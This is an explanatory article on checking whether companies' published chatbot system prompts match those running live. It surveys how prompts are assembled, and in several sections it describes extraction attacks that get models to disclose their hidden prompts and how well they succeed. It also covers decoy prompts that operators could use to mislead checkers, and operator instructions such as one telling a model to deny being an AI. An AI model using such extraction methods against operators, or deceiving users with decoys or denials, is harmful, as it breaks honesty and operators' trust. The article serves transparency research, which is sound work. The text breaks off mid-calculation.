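# Checking whether published system prompts match those running in production

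## What is a system prompt, and what would it mean for a published one to match the live one?

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the underlying language model at the start of every conversation, ahead of the user's messages. These instructions shape how the chatbot answers, including what name it gives, which tools it can use, how long its replies run and which requests it turns down. *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of prompts from 88 commercial AI products, describes the system prompt as the main means by which developers turn a general-purpose model into a specific product. Users normally don't see the system prompt.

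Most companies keep their system prompts private. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, and xAI, which makes Grok, both publish system prompts for some of their products. But outsiders cannot inspect the servers, so publishing a prompt does not by itself show that the chatbot uses it. Below, "published prompt" means the text a company officially releases as its system prompt, and "live prompt" means the full instructions the deployed chatbot receives in a given conversation. "Fidelity" means how closely the two match.

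The words "in a given conversation" matter because a popular chatbot has a great many live prompts, and software assembles each one when it is needed.

### How the server builds a live prompt

Assembling a system prompt starts with a core text. For Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic launched in September 2026, the published core covers topics such as the tone of replies, song lyrics, illegal drugs and the model's knowledge cutoff date. The core is fairly short compared with the whole prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) puts the average official Claude prompt at 3,080 words and the average leaked counterpart at 20,215.

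Much of the difference consists of prompt layers, blocks of instructions that the server adds when a feature is on. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 where its rules for ending an abusive conversation came from, since the published prompt had none. The model answered that the core prompt was followed by blocks that depended on what the session had enabled: memory notes, tools for searching past chats, web search and citation guidelines, and instructions for creating files. A model's account of its own input should be treated with some caution, but this arrangement is common, and xAI's published files show it too.

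Those files are templates in Jinja, a language for writing text with conditional parts. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版*, a Chinese developer site's copy of the Grok 3 template from May 2025, includes a sentence about searching the web and posts on X that the server drops if a "disable search" flag is on. The server adds several lines about remembering earlier conversations only if an "enable memory" flag is on. The files xAI published therefore don't show the finished prompt for any particular user, because they don't include that user's flag settings.

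Templates also contain variables, which are placeholders that the server fills in at run time. The Fable 5.1 prompt has one, for the current date and time, a few lines from the end. Willison points out that putting it there makes sense for caching, because a server can reuse its work on the start of a prompt as long as that part stays identical.

Users can also switch some features on and off, including web search, according to Anthropic's published Fable 5.1 prompt. Some defaults depend on the customer's plan. Anthropic's *Release notes* for August 2026 state that memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise organizations.

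Suppose two people use the same Claude model on the same afternoon. One has a Pro plan, with memory on and web search off. The other has a Team plan at work, with memory off and web search on. The Pro user may well receive the core prompt that Anthropic publishes, plus memory notes. The Team user receives a different version of the core prompt, which Anthropic does not publish, plus instructions for searching and citing. Their live prompts would differ, but this would not be evidence that Anthropic had deceived anyone.

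Instructions can also be added during a conversation. Willison, in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”*, describes a "study mode" in OpenAI's ChatGPT, which OpenAI built from custom system instructions and which users can start by typing a short command. He also describes a goal-setting feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, that appears to work by injecting another prompt at the end of a turn. So a text that contains every instruction at the start of a conversation may be missing some later.

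The operator's text may also not come first. *Position is Power* (2025) ranks the model developer's instructions above those of the deployer, the business that builds a product on the model, and puts the user's messages last. In August 2025 Willison found evidence of developer text while using GPT-5 through OpenAI's API, the interface by which outside software calls a model. His system prompt told the model to speak French, and when he asked for the current date, it gave the right one in French. Nothing he had written contained the date, so OpenAI must have been supplying it in text of its own. Even the operator of a product built on another company's model may therefore not know the whole live prompt.

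### Who publishes what

Anthropic has the longest record of publishing system prompts. It has published Claude's since August 2024, with an archive that goes back to Claude 3, and now gives each model its own page with dated entries. These prompts apply to the Claude website and the desktop and mobile apps, but not to the API. Willison notes that Anthropic publishes none for Claude Code, its coding agent, or for Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Even for the apps, Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives only one version of the core prompt for current models, "used in some chats with web search turned off", while other chats use other versions.

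xAI opened a public repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in May 2025, after an unauthorized prompt change led Grok to make racially charged statements. xAI describes the contents as prompts for the Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot on X. The fullest inventory is in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. It lists Grok 4 on grok.com and X, Grok 3, the feature that explains posts on X, the bot, and the prefix text that xAI injects ahead of API requests. That last item makes xAI's coverage wider than Anthropic's in one respect.

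It may also be more out of date. According to the index, xAI "regularly" releases the full text, but the last update was in December 2025, and the index's evidence runs to 3 June 2026. The assessed model was Grok 4.1, which the inventory does not name. xAI may have changed nothing in those months, though that would be a long time without changes for a company that had adjusted its prompts within days of trouble in July 2025. By April 2026, Willison was calling Anthropic the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its user-facing chat systems (*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, 2026), which excludes xAI.

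In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found no transparency on system prompts for the deployed models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. It had reached the same verdict on the first three in its 2025 edition, so a year of complaints about hidden prompts seems not to have changed their practice. Some of these companies do show the prompts of their coding tools, because the tools are open source. Anyone can read the base instructions of OpenAI's Codex or the prompt files of Mistral's Vibe, but neither tool is the chatbot that most people use.

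OpenAI offers a different kind of disclosure. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a long public document on how its models should behave, describes itself as the company's primary means of transparency. It promises more transparency when OpenAI changes behavior "in significant ways", for example through system messages. This commits OpenAI to telling people about important changes, but it doesn't give outsiders a published system prompt to compare with the live one.

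*Prompt Governance?* (2026) lists the usual reasons for keeping system prompts secret: protecting proprietary information, making attacks on the prompt harder, and preserving safety constraints. However, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories, which include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to including the system prompt in a report on each model. That report goes to the EU's AI Office, so it doesn't help members of the public who want to check a published prompt.

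### Four tests of fidelity

"The published prompt matches the live one" can mean at least four things, and a text can satisfy one while failing another.

- **Same wording.** Every passage of the published prompt appears word for word in the live prompt, once the server has filled in the template variables.
- **Nothing left out.** Every instruction in the live prompt appears in the published prompt.
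- **Same date.** The published text is the version that the server was loading at the time of the conversation.
- **Same product.** The published text belongs to the app, model and mode that the user has open.

The wording test requires every passage in the published prompt to appear in the live prompt, while the completeness test requires every passage in the live prompt to appear in the published one. A company that published a single authentic sentence from its live prompt would pass the wording test but fail the completeness test about as badly as possible.

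Fable 5.1's published prompt contains a worked example in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. The model declines to draw Sonic and offers a "grinning comet-tailed skateboarding axolotl" instead. When Willison typed the parent's request into the live chatbot, it offered the same axolotl in nearly the same sentences. The far simpler explanation is that the live prompt contained the passage, though the model could have absorbed the example in training. The published wording of this passage therefore seems to match the live wording.

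Yet the same chatbot could also recite rules for ending a conversation that the published prompt does not contain. The rules it recited tell it to try several times to redirect the person before giving a warning, and they also cover users who ask for the chat to end. They differ from the previous model's published prompt, which asked for a single warning, so the chatbot was not just repeating that prompt. The current published prompt was apparently accurate but incomplete.

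A published prompt can also seem not to match the live one because the two are compared on different dates. On 19 November 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two existing models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, saying that Claude need not apologize to people who are needlessly rude. Anyone who compared a conversation from the 18th with the page as it stood on the 20th would have found a discrepancy caused only by the difference in dates. Comparing different products can mislead just as easily. In May 2025, Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API what model it was and got a much vaguer answer than the app's prompt provides for, because the app's prompt does not apply to the API.

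None of these failures necessarily breaks a promise. Anthropic calls its text the core prompt and says that it publishes one version of it, so a missing layer makes the publication incomplete but not dishonest. The importance of a gap also depends on what was left out. Omitting a line on how to discuss the company's owner matters more than omitting the description of a weather tool.

### Matching text and matching behavior

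All four tests concern the text of the prompt. People often rely instead on a weaker claim, that the chatbot behaves as the published prompt says it should. This is much easier to check, but it can be true even when the texts differ. The February 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model was otherwise liable to deny it. The prompt for Opus 4.7, two months later, dropped the sentence, which Willison attributes to the model's later knowledge cutoff. If he is right, Opus 4.7 answers correctly with or without the sentence, so asking it who is president would not reveal which prompt it had.

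A chatbot breaking a published rule also doesn't prove that its live prompt differs from the published one, because models follow instructions imperfectly and may ignore part of the prompt they were given. *Prompt Governance?* notes that even a choice between "must" and "should" can change how a model responds, and treats it as an open question whether prompt text is a reliable guide to behavior at all.

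### Why the match matters

People want to read system prompts largely because a prompt can turn a well-trained model against the person using it. Lin and colleagues found at least one instruction working against users' interests in roughly 40% of the products they audited. One prompt told the model "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant". Publication is a good defense against such instructions, since a company would be embarrassed to print them, but it works only if the published prompt is the one in use. An operator that wanted its chatbot to go easy on the operator's owner could put the instruction in a layer it never publishes, run it for a weekend between two updates of the public page, or apply it only to the bot on a social network and not to the one on its website. Every sentence of the published prompt would still be authentic, and a reader would find nothing wrong.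 Something close to this happened with Grok in July 2025. xAI blamed a line in the prompt for antisemitic posts, and Willison noticed that the line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts.

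## How do outsiders read the prompt of a live chatbot?

Outsiders can read a live prompt in two ways. They can get the chatbot to output it, which researchers call extraction, or, with some products, find it in software on their own computer. Extraction works on far more products, but the model generates the extracted text and may get it wrong.

### Why a chatbot can output its own prompt

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The system prompt comes first and the user's message follows. Labels mark where each part begins, but they are only conventions (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*). The model's architecture does not separate the system prompt from the user's message, so the model has to learn in training which one takes priority when they conflict.

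Das, Amini and Wu (2025), in *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, put this as a probability. Let s₁ to sₙ be the tokens of the system prompt, and q₁ to qₘ the tokens of the user's query. The model then draws each token rₜ of its reply from

P(rₜ | s₁, …, sₙ, q₁, …, qₘ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The model receives the system prompt in the same input as the user's query and the reply so far. It can therefore copy from the prompt just as it can copy from a document the user pasted in, and language models are very good at repeating text from their input. An operator can't withhold the prompt from the model, because the prompt only affects the reply if it is in the model's input.

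Operators can train the model not to disclose the prompt, or add an instruction not to disclose it. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, studied why such instructions often fail. A model chooses each new token using attention, a mechanism that gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to one, so more weight on one passage means less on another. The researchers found that early in a reply to a request for the prompt, weight shifted from the instruction not to disclose it to the request, which they call attention drift.

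They trace the drift to two causes. The request's tokens get higher match scores than the instruction's, and softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, magnifies the difference. Softmax is exponential, so a token that scores two points higher than another gets about seven times its weight. A modest lead for the request can therefore leave the instruction with very little influence.

### Kinds of extraction

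In the simplest method, a person writes a request by hand, and most other methods automate that step. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes systems that search for effective queries on stand-in models and then try them on the real target. Other researchers train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for the text it recovers. Multi-turn methods use each reply to decide what to send next.

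In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a coding agent to extract system prompts. The agent chooses among 28 strategies that the researchers wrote in advance, half for single messages and half for longer conversations. It favors strategies that have worked best on the current target, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried, and can make up to 20 attempts per model.

### Measuring extraction against known prompts

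Readers could not tell how accurate early reports of extracted prompts were, because hardly anyone outside the companies had an independent copy of the real prompts. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) avoided this problem by hiding prompts they already had and trying to recover them.

Their paper, which they revised in 2024, treats a chatbot service as a function. The service holds a hidden prompt p, takes a query q from the user, and returns LM(p, q), the language model's reply to both. The outsider sends a series of queries a₁ to aₖ, starting a new conversation each time, and builds a guess g from all the replies:

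g = reconstruct(LM(p, a₁), …, LM(p, aₖ))

"Reconstruct" can mean any way of processing the replies. The researchers trained a second model to estimate how likely each reply was to be right, based on the other replies, and picked the one with the highest estimate.

They scored each guess in two ways.

- **Exact match.** Every sentence of p appears word for word somewhere in g.
- **Approximate match.** At least 90% of the tokens in p also appear in g, in the same order, though other text may come between them.

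Under the approximate measure, a guess can pass despite trivial differences, such as capital letters or spacing, but also despite serious ones. Suppose a 200-token prompt contains the sentence "Never criticize the company's owner", and the guess is missing only the word "never". It still recovers about 99.5% of the prompt, so it passes. If the prompt had 3,080 words, the average length of Claude's official ones, a guess could lack roughly 300 words and still pass.

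Both measures also count only how much of the real prompt is in the guess, so a guess that contained the whole prompt plus five made-up sentences would score perfectly. The additions matter little to someone who wants to steal a prompt, but they can mislead someone checking a published one, because a made-up sentence in an extraction looks just like an instruction that the company left out.

The test set had 853 prompts from three sources: 500 task instructions written by a language model, 200 opening messages that people had sent to ChatGPT, and 153 role descriptions from a public list, such as one for a food critic. The researchers wrote five queries by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. They tested 11 models, using all 105 queries per prompt on every model except GPT-4, where they used only 15 to save money. GPT-4's scores are therefore not strictly comparable with the rest.

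Average approximate recovery ran from 68% to 95%. These are the averages over the three sources for five of the models:

| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |
| Vicuna 1.5-13B | 42.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |

For Vicuna 1.5-13B, more than half of all guesses recovered at least 90% of the prompt but got at least one sentence wrong. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Llama models had built-in markers separating the system prompt from the user's text, but attackers still extracted most of their prompts. Zhang and colleagues also report that more capable models leaked slightly more, but the correlation was only 0.28, which is very weak evidence with 11 models.

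These percentages come from 2023 models tested under easy conditions. The models had no instructions to keep their prompts private, and the ChatGPT messages were at most 256 tokens long, while a live Claude prompt can run to tens of thousands of words. The researchers later tested live products, including Claude 3, but had no ground truth for most of them.

### How readily current models disclose

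Most models in 2026 can still be made to disclose some of their system prompt. Serpa and colleagues put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told the models never to reveal it. An AI agent directed by a researcher then tried to extract the code, and succeeded with 296 models (82%). Of the rest, 50 were still pending when the study ended and the researchers discarded 17. A model could not have guessed the code, so each success proves that text from the system prompt came out. However, extracting 16 characters once does not show that anyone could extract an accurate copy of a prompt thousands of words long.

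Yang and colleagues tested 1,200 apps in public use on six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze. On each platform, between 81% and 93.5% of the apps leaked their prompts, 1,064 in all. About 52% of the developers whose apps leaked had included an instruction against it. If a developer didn't confirm a leak, the researchers counted it only when the same query produced consistent text in at least seven of ten tries and two reviewers agreed. Many of these apps are custom assistants built on a large company's model, so the results are weaker evidence about that company's own chatbot.

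Zheng and colleagues counted an extraction as successful if a model's repeated answers agreed in meaning. By that standard, they succeeded with all 41 commercial models they tried in January 2026. A single direct request was enough for 33, and the other eight, mainly OpenAI's GPT models, took several turns. Only one model, Grok, gave its prompt word for word. Another 29% gave detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% gave little more than a name and some generic principles about being helpful and harmless.

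One model in 41 is the more useful figure for checking a published prompt, because a paraphrase can't show that the wording matches. Another problem is that the researchers reached these models through an API, and Anthropic's published prompts, for example, don't apply to its API. Some of the vaguer answers may describe how a company trained its model rather than any hidden prompt.

Findings also seem to conflict on whether telling a model to keep its prompt private helps protect it. Das and colleagues found that such an instruction cut successful extractions from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 to zero on all three of their prompt collections. Without it, their best method had succeeded on 80% of the longer prompts with GPT-4.1. Zheng and colleagues gave a similar instruction to four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that extraction got only 6% worse.

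Much of the conflict between the two studies probably comes from how they scored extractions. Both used software that rates how close two texts are in meaning, with 1 as the top score. Das and colleagues counted an extraction only if it scored at least 0.9. The other study averaged its scores and got just 0.72 before the models were told not to reveal their prompts. The two scales may not be exactly comparable, but a simple instruction could well stop a model from giving a near-perfect copy while still letting it reveal the gist.

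Some companies hardly try to hide their prompts. In July 2025, Willison asked ChatGPT in several ways for the instructions behind its study mode and got the same text each time. He said OpenAI mostly seemed to have stopped hiding its prompts, but two weeks later he found it very hard to get GPT-5's prompt through the API.

A refusal can be hard to interpret. Also in July 2025, a user asked Grok 4 Heavy, then a $300-a-month version of Grok, for its prompt and got a message saying it could not show the prompt. This seemed to contradict an xAI employee's statement that the company doesn't protect its prompts. Willison then learned that a display fault might be the cause, since another user had obtained some text by asking for different formatting. Soon afterward he added that this text might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, which Heavy could have found by searching the web.

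### Reading the prompt from software on the user's machine

Users of some products can read the system prompt without asking the model for it. Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, OpenAI's Codex CLI and xAI's Grok Build are coding agents, programs that let a model read and edit files on a user's computer. Part of each program runs on that computer, where it puts together a system prompt and sends it to the company's servers. The user can read the prompt in the program's code or capture it as the program sends it.

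Codex CLI is the easy case because OpenAI released its source code with the program in April 2025. Willison (2025) quoted the main prompt in *openai/codex* the same day. A year later, readers of the code found that the instructions for GPT-5.5 told the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons or several other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* describes the file containing these instructions as what looks like the entire system prompt for coding. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the creature rule appears twice in the file. A model summarizing its own guidelines could easily omit such an odd rule, and would be even less likely to mention the repetition.

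Gemini CLI is open source too, so anyone can read its exact prompt in the source files without querying it. This allowed Zheng and colleagues to compare the prompt their agent extracted with the real text. The agent scored 0.87 for similarity in meaning on Gemini CLI, or 0.92 when they added another team's ready-made queries to its strategies. On Codex CLI it scored 0.67 with or without those queries.

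xAI opened the code of Grok Build in July 2026, after users discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to xAI's cloud storage. Willison found the main prompt in one template file and the prompt for subagents, the helpers to which the main agent hands off tasks, in another. Oddly, only the subagent prompt forbids revealing its contents. xAI released the code in a single batch with no history, so the files don't show which prompts earlier versions used.

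Anthropic has not released the source code of Claude Code, but the prompts are inside the program that users download. Piebald, a company that makes developer tools, uses a script to extract them from each new release and collects them in *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026). By June 2026 the collection held more than 500 separate pieces of text and a record of changes across 216 versions. Piebald guarantees that the texts are exactly what Claude Code uses, apart from variables that the program fills in at run time.

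Exact text also lets outsiders compare versions of a prompt precisely. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, a developer's blog post, reports that the main prompt went from 188 lines to 169 between versions 1 and 2, with 26 lines removed and seven added. A strict rule to answer in fewer than four lines became a remark that concise answers are generally that short. An extraction that captured only the prompt's meaning might have missed this change.

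A given session uses only some of the five hundred pieces of text, so the full set is not a live prompt. Outsiders got a fuller view of the selection rules on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally released the source code, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*. In a statement quoted by TechSpot (2026), the company blamed human error in packaging the release.

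Breunig (2026), in *How Claude Code Builds a System Prompt*, used the code to list each section of the prompt and the conditions for including it. Some sections are always included, while others depend on the user's settings, such as a preferred language, or on which tools are available. Some instructions also differ for Anthropic's own staff. The instruction for outside users was to be "extra concise", while the staff version told the model to write for a person who can't see most of its work. Outside users could not have extracted the staff version because it was never in their prompts. Staff prompts also have a slot for extra text from an internal configuration, but the code doesn't show what that text is.

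A user can see the finished prompt for one session by capturing what the program sends. Willison did this with Claude Code in October 2025 and found an instruction to look up the online documentation when users ask about the tool.

Text from any of these places is better evidence than a chatbot's own report, because a chatbot can refuse, paraphrase or make up an answer. Anyone with the same version of the program can also check the text in its files. The main weakness is that the company's servers may change or add to the text.

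OpenAI's *Commit graph* (2025), a dated list of changes to Codex's code, shows that in December 2025 programmers added a "remote models" feature and made it possible to override the built-in base instructions. The instructions in the public source code may therefore differ from those a particular user's copy of Codex is using. Vaughan points to a better source, a file on the user's computer where Codex stores its active instructions.

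A user who records everything their computer sends to a chatbot will not see text that the server adds later. The hidden text that OpenAI put ahead of API users' own prompts for GPT-5 is a likely example. One user extracted a version that included the date and set the desired length of answers to 3 on a scale from 1 to 10. Willison could not confirm the full text, but when he asked the model about this setting, it also gave a value of about 3.

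Reading client software also doesn't help with ordinary web chatbots, because their servers assemble the whole prompt. This makes it harder to check Anthropic, which publishes prompts for its Claude chat apps, where outsiders need extraction to see the live text, but not for Claude Code, where they can read most of it themselves.

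## How can anyone tell whether an extracted prompt is real?

Text extracted from a web chatbot may be its live prompt. It may also be an invented prompt, which is plausible text the model makes up when someone asks for its instructions, or a decoy prompt, which is false text the operator has told the model to give. Or the model may have copied a prompt from a web page or its training data and presented it as its own.

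Outsiders usually try to rule these out by repeating the extraction in different ways and seeing whether the results agree. This consistency check works fairly well against invented prompts, but hardly at all against decoys and copies.

### Why people trust extractions

In July 2025, irthomasthomas opened a discussion on the forum Hacker News titled *Grok 4 Heavy Protects it's System prompt*. One commenter asked why people think models report their prompts accurately. Willison gave the usual reasons: different people using different tricks get the same text, language models are very good at repeating text they have just received, and he had never seen an invented prompt that fooled people.

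The first reason is the strongest. A model chooses its words partly at random, so if it invented a long, detailed prompt, it would probably invent a different one if asked differently. The second reason shows only that a model can copy text, and that text could be a decoy.

The third reason is weaker than it sounds, because people without the real prompt could not know that an invented one had fooled them. A model can also output part of another model's prompt. System Prompt Open (2026), a gallery of extractions from the team behind *Just Ask*, reports that Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 sometimes began its answer with the known opening of GPT-4's system prompt before correcting itself, so someone who read only the first lines could have mistaken GPT-4's prompt for Qwen's.

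Companies occasionally confirm an extraction. The Decoder reports that an outsider named Wang extracted the prompts behind almost all the AI features of Notion, a note-taking app, within two hours. A Notion developer then said that some matched the originals word for word, while some parts were in a different order.

### Turning agreement into a probability

Because Zhang and colleagues already had the prompts they were trying to recover, they could measure how often agreement between extractions meant that an extraction was right. They trained the model that picked their best guess on 16,000 extractions. For each extraction eᵢ, this model also reads other extractions of the same prompt and predicts how much of the real prompt eᵢ contains. The order in which it reads the others can affect its prediction f, so the researchers average over different orders, written π:

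P(eᵢ) = E_π[ f(eᵢ | π(eⱼ≠ᵢ)) ]

They treat the result as the probability that the extraction succeeded. When this probability was above 90%, the extraction had succeeded more than 90% of the time for five of the models they tested, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B.

This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate extractions, at least for short prompts and models from 2023. But every model in the experiment had a real prompt, and none had instructions to give a false one, so the results can't show how well the method would detect a decoy or what it would do with a model that had no system prompt.

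For live products, the researchers used a simpler check. They asked for the prompt in several languages, translated the answers into English and compared them. The versions they got from Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 agreed with one another, but they lacked three sentences from a prompt posted publicly and dated nine days earlier, and they included one sentence that wasn't in it. The researchers think Anthropic may have updated the prompt in between. That is plausible, since a model inventing a prompt would be unlikely to omit the same three sentences in every language. But the posted prompt could also have belonged to another Claude 3 model, and a consistency check can't distinguish these explanations.

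### What the *Just Ask* study measured

*Just Ask*, in which Zheng and colleagues reported success with all 41 commercial models they tried, relies heavily on consistency. The researchers used software that converts each answer into a vector, a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two answers with vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

sim = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

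They compared answers to the same kind of request, compared answers to different kinds, and averaged the two scores. An average of at least 0.7 counted as a successful extraction.

The 100% success rate depends on the threshold of 0.7, which the researchers chose after looking at the scores of successful and failed attempts. The rate would have been 90% at 0.75, 73% at 0.80, and 46% at 0.85.

The study's own worked example suggests that the 0.7 threshold is too low. In it, an assistant made by "Company Y" describes itself once as helpful, harmless and honest, and once as helpful, safe and truthful, adding both times that it declines harmful or illegal requests. The two answers score 0.891, although almost any assistant would describe itself this way with or without a system prompt. Most of the 41 models gave little more than this kind of general description, so the agreement between their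 answers may be very weak evidence that the extracted prompts are real.

Invented answers can also agree with each other. In *Shared Imagination*, researchers had one language model write questions about made-up concepts, for example in physics, and had other models answer them. The models answered with "remarkable consistency", so a single model can presumably give the same invented account of itself several times.

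Some individual results in *Just Ask* look doubtful for this reason.

- **Wrong developer.** Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer and still passed. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, attributed itself to StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the agent asked, and scored 0.77.
- **Fictional template.** The agent questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex over 11 turns and ended by asking for a complete template, which it presented as a fictional example. The researchers had in effect asked for an invented prompt and counted it as an extraction.
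- **Denial.** Claude Opus 4.5 described its principles but denied having a document that it could quote. It scored 0.87.
- **Single answer.** The log for MiniMax M2.1 describes one extraction and states that no more validation was needed. Yet the results list gives the model two consistency scores, and one answer is not enough to calculate either.

System prompts often begin by stating the model's name and developer. A model with such a line in its input would be unlikely to name the wrong developer, so several of the models that did may have had no system prompt to extract.

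### Was the app's prompt there to extract?

Zheng and colleagues reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' APIs. A consumer app's prompt may be absent when its model is reached through OpenRouter, and no extraction method could then recover it. This is an inference, because the researchers did not independently establish which of the 41 models had hidden prompts, but it can be checked against what is known about particular companies.

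The inference fits Claude well. Claude Opus 4.5 may have been right when it denied having a document to quote, since Anthropic's app prompts don't apply to its API. The inference is also plausible for the 29 models in the study that were either open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, or versions that others had trained further, because a company that hosts such a model doesn't need to add a system prompt.

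But some APIs do add a system prompt. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, describes the test in which GPT-5 knew the date without being told. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that xAI puts a safety prompt before the developer's instructions in every conversation. Zheng and colleagues tested the next version, Grok 4.1 Fast. If xAI still added a safety prompt, Grok had real text to copy, which could explain why it was the only model to quote its prompt.

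Mintlify's *Grok API*, an unofficial page, gives a short prompt of this kind, with five rules inside "policy" tags. The text that Zheng and colleagues extracted also has policy tags, but it includes details about the SuperGrok subscription, which seem to belong in a prompt for the app. The API's prompt may have been longer than the unofficial version, or Grok may have added the details from its training. The inference that the app's prompt was missing is therefore stronger for Claude than for Grok.

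### How consistency compares with accuracy

Zheng and colleagues concede that, for models without a public prompt, their score measures agreement rather than accuracy. They defend it mainly by citing tests where they knew the real prompt, in which consistency and similarity to that prompt had a correlation of 0.94.

A correlation of 0.94 means that the two scores rose and fell together very closely. It does not mean that they were equal. If three extractions scored 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for consistency but 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for accuracy, the correlation would be a perfect 1. Three models in the study have both a consistency score from the main experiment and an accuracy score from a test with a planted prompt:

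| Model | Consistency | Similarity to planted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.91 | 0.79 |

The columns come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough. Still, each of the three models produced extracted prompts that matched one another more closely than they matched the planted prompt, and the gap was large for Claude.

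The planted prompts were also a poor test because the researchers built them from what the models had said about their instructions in the main experiment. A model that ignored its planted prompt and described itself as usual could therefore have scored fairly well. The unguessable codes that Serpa and colleagues planted were a much better test.

Anthropic accidentally released Claude Code's source in March 2026, which gave Zheng and colleagues a better test. They had extracted the prompts of several Claude Code agents in January and could now compare four of those prompts with the source. *System Prompt Open* (x-zheng16, 2026), the gallery's code repository, lists the accuracy of each one. The table below shows these figures beside the consistency scores from the original study.

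| Agent | Consistency | Accuracy | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 0.90 | 95% | One item missing from a list of restrictions |
| Plan | 0.91 | 93% | Small additions to the output format |
| General-purpose | 0.94 | 90% | An instruction about completeness missing |
| Main | 0.95 | 85% | Two whole sections missing |

These results show that extraction can recover most of a real prompt. But the more consistent extractions were less accurate, with a correlation of about −0.95 across the four agents, almost the exact opposite of the figure in the paper. Four cases are far too few to establish a general pattern, and Anthropic may have changed some of the text between January and March. Even so, they show how a consistency check can fail. If a model leaves out the same two sections every time, its answers can still agree on everything else, and the check won't reveal the gap.

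For someone checking a published prompt, the missing sections could be the very ones that the company had left out of its publication.

### Grok's published prompt as ground truth

Zheng and colleagues also checked their method against the prompt xAI published on GitHub. The prompt they extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the published one, and they present this as evidence that the extraction was genuine.

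This is reasonable for someone who already trusts xAI's publication and wants to test an extraction method. But using the same result to show that the publication is faithful would be circular, because the researchers assumed it was.

A match can still support both at once if the model had no other way of getting the published text, since a model is very unlikely to invent several hundred words that happen to match a company's GitHub page. But Grok could have learned some of the text in training, because xAI had been publishing Grok's prompts since May 2025 and released Grok 4.1 Fast that November.

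The score of 0.89 is also weaker evidence than it looks, since the two generic self-descriptions from "Company Y" scored about the same. The policy tags and subscription details are better evidence that Grok was reproducing a particular document, though they don't show where Grok got it.

Researchers can test an extraction method on prompts whose text is known from another source, such as the source code of Claude Code or Gemini CLI. If the method works well on those, it probably works on similar chatbots whose prompts outsiders can't read. This argument relies on analogy, and it is weaker for a chatbot that resists extraction or can search the web for its own prompt.

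### The decoy objection

In the Hacker News discussion, a commenter called mvdtnz pointed out that a model could give a false prompt without inventing it. The real prompt could tell the model to reveal one block of text when asked and keep the rest secret. A decoy like this would easily pass consistency checks, because it would be in the model's input and the model would copy it as faithfully as anything else.

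Willison replied that someone would eventually uncover such an instruction. He had seen plenty of leaked prompts that included instructions not to reveal them, going back to Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023.

This is a fairly good answer for popular chatbots. The instruction to lie would have to be in the same input as everything else, so extraction could expose it, and a great many people try. A company would also have a lot to lose if they succeeded. But Willison's examples are prompts that told a model to keep quiet, not to lie. People who get a refusal know there is something left to find, while people who get a convincing decoy have a reason to stop looking. A decoy might also need to last only a few weeks, and exposing it could take longer than that.

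An operator could use a decoy prompt without mentioning it in the real one. In the same discussion, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard said that a separate program seemed to monitor Grok 4 Heavy's output and cancel it when the prompt began to appear. Such a program could presumably replace the output with a decoy instead, and the real prompt would then contain no instruction to lie.

Nobody in the discussion gave an example of a real decoy. They may be very rare, or the successful ones may have gone unnoticed.

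### How much agreement should change someone's mind

A calculation shows what a consistency check can and can't do. Suppose someone thinks an extracted prompt has an 80% chance of being genuine, a 15% chance of being invented by the model, and a 5% chance of being a decoy or a copy. They repeat the extraction in a different way and get the same text.

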